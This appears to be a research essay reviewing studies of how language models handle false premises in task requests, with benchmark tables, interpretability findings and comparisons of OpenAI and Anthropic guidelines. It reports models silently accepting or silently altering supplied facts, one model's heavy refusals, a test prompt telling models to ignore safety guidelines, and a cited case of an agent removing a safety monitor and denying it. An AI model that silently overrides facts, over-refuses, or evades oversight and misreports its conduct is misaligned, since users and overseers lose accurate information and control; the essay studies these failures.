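Models that correct a false claim when it appears alone often fail to correct it when it is part of a task request. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this correction suppression and tests for it with 300 short requests that each contain a false assumption. One asks about the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", although customers first received the car in 2012.

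Eight models answered each request by itself and then inside up to ten versions of a routine task. In a task, the user might mention writing a thesis and ask for 50 words in a particular format, with no extra explanations.

GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims on their own and 10.0% inside the tasks. Chen and colleagues counted a claim as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of the ten versions, so the second figure understates how often the model resisted claims in a typical task. When they used a single task that combined all the components, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the claims and accepted another 5.3% with some hedging.

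The two results are compatible. A model that accepts a claim 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of accepting it at least once in ten independent attempts. The table shows both measures for five of the models, in percent of claims.

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected alone, never fully accepted in a task | Fully accepted in one combined task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
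| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 13.7 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 15.0 | 60.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 17.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 68.3 | 4.0 |

GPT-5.1 ranked last of the eight models on the ten-attempt measure, but in the combined task it accepted half as many claims as DeepSeek-V3.2. Someone deciding whether to rely on one answer needs the single-task figure.

The researchers had also asked for some of this silence. In another test, every prompt set a 50-word limit, and they strengthened the wording that discouraged comment in steps. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model fully accepted.

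| Wording added to the request | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 17.3 | 26.3 |
| No extra explanations | 18.3 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| No need to verify the basics | 61.0 | 84.0 | 38.3 |
| Ready to publish as it stands | 87.3 | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| State it as fact, no disclaimers | 90.0 | 97.3 | 55.0 |
| The same, and ignore safety guidelines | 38.0 | 75.3 | 30.7 |

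The last wording probably backfired because it triggered refusals learned in safety training, as Chen and colleagues suggest. A model that states a claim as fact when the user has asked it to is following an instruction, but the user presumably didn't know the claim was false. People who ask for no extra explanations usually want to avoid padding, and most would still want to know that their thesis has the wrong date.

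The models sometimes accepted claims without comment even when the prompt hadn't discouraged comment. A length limit alone raised GPT-5.1's rate of full acceptance from 0.7% to 9.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 1.3% to 17.7%. Lack of space can't fully explain this. In prompts that also discouraged comment, Gemini accepted 14.7% of the claims with no limit, 29.3% with a limit of 50 words, and 39.5% with a limit of 3,000. Perhaps a word limit makes the request look like one for a finished text, which wouldn't normally include remarks to the user.

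Some items have no clear-cut answer. One asks for the key points of Einstein's Nobel speech "for his theory of relativity". He won the prize for the photoelectric effect, but his Nobel lecture, given in Gothenburg in 1923, was about relativity, so a good answer would summarise the lecture and briefly correct the reason for the prize. Other items compare AI models that didn't exist when the researchers wrote the questions. As with recent news, a model should say that it doesn't know of the product, not that the product doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues sensibly count it as a correction when a model says that it can't verify the claim.

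They also count an answer as a correction if it silently fixes or omits the falsehood. Their correction rates therefore measure whether the falsehood ended up in the answer, and give little evidence of whether the user learned of the mistake.

### Is the model knowingly silent?

Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the error but fail to act on it. The best evidence is that the same model corrects the claim when it stands alone. Their measurements inside Qwen3.5-9B provide weaker support than the title suggests. The model's surprise at the words of the false claim had a correlation of 0.96 between the two conditions, so claims that were more surprising in one were generally more surprising in the other. This doesn't show that the surprise was equally strong in both, or that it came from falsehood rather than unusual wording.

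In the early layers, the model also attended to the claim only about 0.6 times as much when a task surrounded it. Some of this drop would occur anyway, because a longer prompt gives the model more to attend to. In later layers, the claim received at least twice as much attention inside a task as alone, which a longer prompt can't explain. Chen and colleagues think the model's compliance is already determined by then.

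They distinguish correction suppression from sycophancy. The persistent user in Dutta and colleagues' experiment wanted the model to agree. A student who wants 50 words on the Model S has no reason to defend the year 2008 and would probably welcome the correction. Training a model not to flatter people may therefore not reduce correction suppression. The distinction is less clear when a prompt asks for no disclaimers, because that request indicates what would please the user.

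Nor is it sycophantic to express a false record as instructed, as in the White Mountain test.

### Correcting too much and too little

Models from the same company can do very well on one of these tests and very badly on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely left a false premise unchallenged. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the largest faithfulness gap that Zahraei and colleagues measured, mainly because it refused so often. The versions and tasks differ, but a general tendency to challenge false claims would produce both results. That tendency helps when the user asks about the world but hurts when the user asks what a document says.

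For this reason, making a model more or less sceptical overall only trades one error for the other. Chen and colleagues took 134 cases in which Qwen3.5-9B had accepted a false claim inside a task, and pushed the model's internal state in a direction associated with correcting. It then corrected 58.2% of the claims, compared with 20.5% when they added an instruction to check facts. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. All 134 claims were false, so the comparison doesn't test whether the altered model would also object to true ones. It might, given that the fine-tuning by Li and colleagues made a model reject more valid corrections.

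A better aim is for the model to work out which kind of fact the user has supplied, because each kind needs a different response.

A model may challenge a user's **claims about the world**, provided the user can see that it has done so. If the user asks a question, the model can include the correction in its answer. If the user wants a summary or a paragraph to paste into a thesis, the model should keep its objection separate from the text so that the user can delete it. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B did this for 24.4% of the opposing documents on sensitive subjects, reporting the claim accurately and adding a disclaimer. Banning opinions can remove these disclaimers, as it did for the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

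A model should normally not correct **what users report about themselves**. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of software that extracts clinical notes, which should preserve a patient's reported symptoms even when they conflict with medical knowledge. An unusual symptom may be the most important thing in the record, and a doctor can't investigate it if the software has replaced it with a common one.

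Users can make mistakes when they report facts about themselves. If someone gives two different birth dates in one form, the model should ask which is right. Self-reports can also contain claims about the world. "My chest hurts" describes a sensation, but "I'm having a heart attack" is partly a diagnosis, which a model may question without doubting the pain. The belief tests depend on the same distinction between what users report about themselves and what they claim about the world.

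The only honest ways to handle a **stipulation** are to follow it or to decline openly. If a puzzle's condition seems trivial or a story's premise seems offensive, the model can point that out. If it instead changes the condition and solves the familiar puzzle, it hasn't answered the user's question. When a stipulation is impossible to satisfy, as when an equation has no solution, the correct answer is to explain that.

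### Is a silent change dishonest?

It is easy to see what is wrong with silently replacing a truth with a falsehood. The harder case is a silent change that makes the text more accurate, like writing 1620 for 2013. The argument that this too is dishonest has four steps:

1. Someone who asks for a summary, a transcription or an edit will use the output in place of the input.
2. The output therefore conveys something beyond its content, namely that the input says the same.
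3. A silent change makes this second message false, even if the new content is true.
4. The reader is unlikely to notice, because not having to read the input was often the reason for asking.

One document claimed that nuclear radiation always kills immediately, but GPT-4o summarised it as evidence refuting that claim. A moderator who relies on the summary to find dangerous misinformation will approve the document. The summary is true about radiation, but it gives the moderator a false belief about what the document says.

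People often welcome silent corrections, and nobody wants a footnote saying that the model changed "teh" to "the". This is compatible with the argument, because its first step doesn't hold for details that the output doesn't purport to preserve, such as the typing errors in the draft of a polished email. The same correction would mislead in a transcription of a historical letter, which does purport to preserve such errors. Names are a risky middle case, since "Micheal" looks like a typo but may be the correct spelling.

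Another reply is that constant flags are a burden. If a model queries every odd detail, users will stop reading the queries, including the important ones. A rough calculation shows when a note is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that the supplied fact is wrong, c the cost of reading a note, L the loss if an error stays in, and M the loss if the model silently changes something that was right. If a note always allows the user to settle the matter, the expected costs are

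following silently: q × L

changing silently: (1 − q) × M

adding a note: c.

The note is the cheapest option when

c/L < q < 1 − c/M.

With the made-up values c = 1, L = 20 and M = 50, a note is the best choice when the chance of an error is between 5% and 98%. The chance that "Teh" is an error is above that range, so the model should just fix it. In the earlier spelling example, a single "Micheal" had a 66% chance of being a mistake at the 2% slip rate, so the model should ask. When the user had written the name twice, the chance fell to 4%, so the model should use the name without comment. Because flags burden the user, the model has good reason to combine them into one note or leave out the trivial ones, but it should make silent changes only when an error is nearly certain or a wrong change would do little harm.

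The calculation covers third parties only if L includes their losses, which a user can't waive on their behalf. Harm to third parties is the strongest reason for departing from the text, since a faithful summary of a false health claim may circulate without the note that accompanied it. That risk is a reason to refuse the task or to put the warning where it will be copied along with the claim, for instance by writing "the post claims" in the same sentence. It isn't a reason to silently reverse the claim, because that hides the dangerous document from anyone trying to deal with it.

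The last reply is that dishonesty requires an intention to deceive. A thermometer that reads two degrees high is unreliable but not dishonest, and much of the evidence on overrides fits unreliability better than dishonesty. A copied fact that weakens between two layers of a network involves no intention to deceive, and commercial models very rarely gave an unfaithful answer after committing to faithfulness in their reasoning.

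This reply shows that not every silent override is a lie. It is a weaker defence of the developer, who knows that the product makes such changes and sells it for summarising documents. It is also weaker when a model misreports its own conduct. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. A model that changes a date and, when asked, denies changing anything has made a false statement about what it did, whatever the reason for the original change. Intent makes little practical difference to the reader of an altered summary, though, because the output is misleading either way and disclosing the change fixes the problem.

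### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec approaches the problem mainly through the user's intent. OpenAI wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". That alone could allow a lot of silent correction, but the Spec limits it by having GPT raise considerations for the user to weigh. For example, GPT can point out that the user may later regret sending an angry email, but, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it should not treat its prediction of what the user might conclude "as a decision the user has already made". By the same logic, GPT can say that 2013 looks wrong, but it shouldn't act as if the user had agreed to 1620.

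OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* had explained part of the reasoning in March. It says that models should follow a chain of command, not their own view of what benefits humanity, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". That passage is about which instructions to obey, but it applies just as well to a model that decides which claims in a document its user may see.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec as requiring a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Changing a fact the user supplied is something the model does, so this requirement covers it. The Spec also requires GPT to approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. As a rule against sycophancy, GPT may not infer such a request from what it thinks the user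 wants to hear.

Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on what the reader comes to believe. Its ban on trying to create false impressions closely fits the case of silently writing 1620, but its exemption for performative assertions lets Claude write the false 2013. Under the constitution, Claude should also read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and share relevant information by default. If Claude declines a task, it should say so, but it needn't always say why. Presenting a deliberately weakened result as full work counts as a form of dishonesty under the constitution.

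Mowshowitz describes the OpenAI document as a set of rules for action and the Anthropic one as an attempt to shape character. For supplied facts, both mostly lead a model to do what the user asked or openly decline, and to say so if something looks wrong. They differ more in where they leave gaps. OpenAI's reliance on the user's "intent" gives its models some room to correct an obvious slip, but it can also excuse a wrong guess. Anthropic's rule against trying to deceive doesn't clearly cover a model that overrides a fact without anything like an attempt to deceive.

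A task that rests on a false premise and forbids comment is a good test of both documents. The OpenAI Spec lets the user direct the work within set limits, which favours silence. But it also warns that a model following instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", and a student who asks for 50 words about a 2008 launch has surely not anticipated that no launch took place that year. Anthropic's default of sharing relevant information also favours a correction. One sentence outside the requested text would satisfy both companies and hardly inconvenience the student.

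Neither company's models reliably behave like this. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, Newsroom America reports, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly departed from Anthropic's text in how it treated documents it disbelieved. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples teach little about difficult cases because several considerations already settle the answers. The Model S request, with its ban on extra explanations, would be a more useful example.
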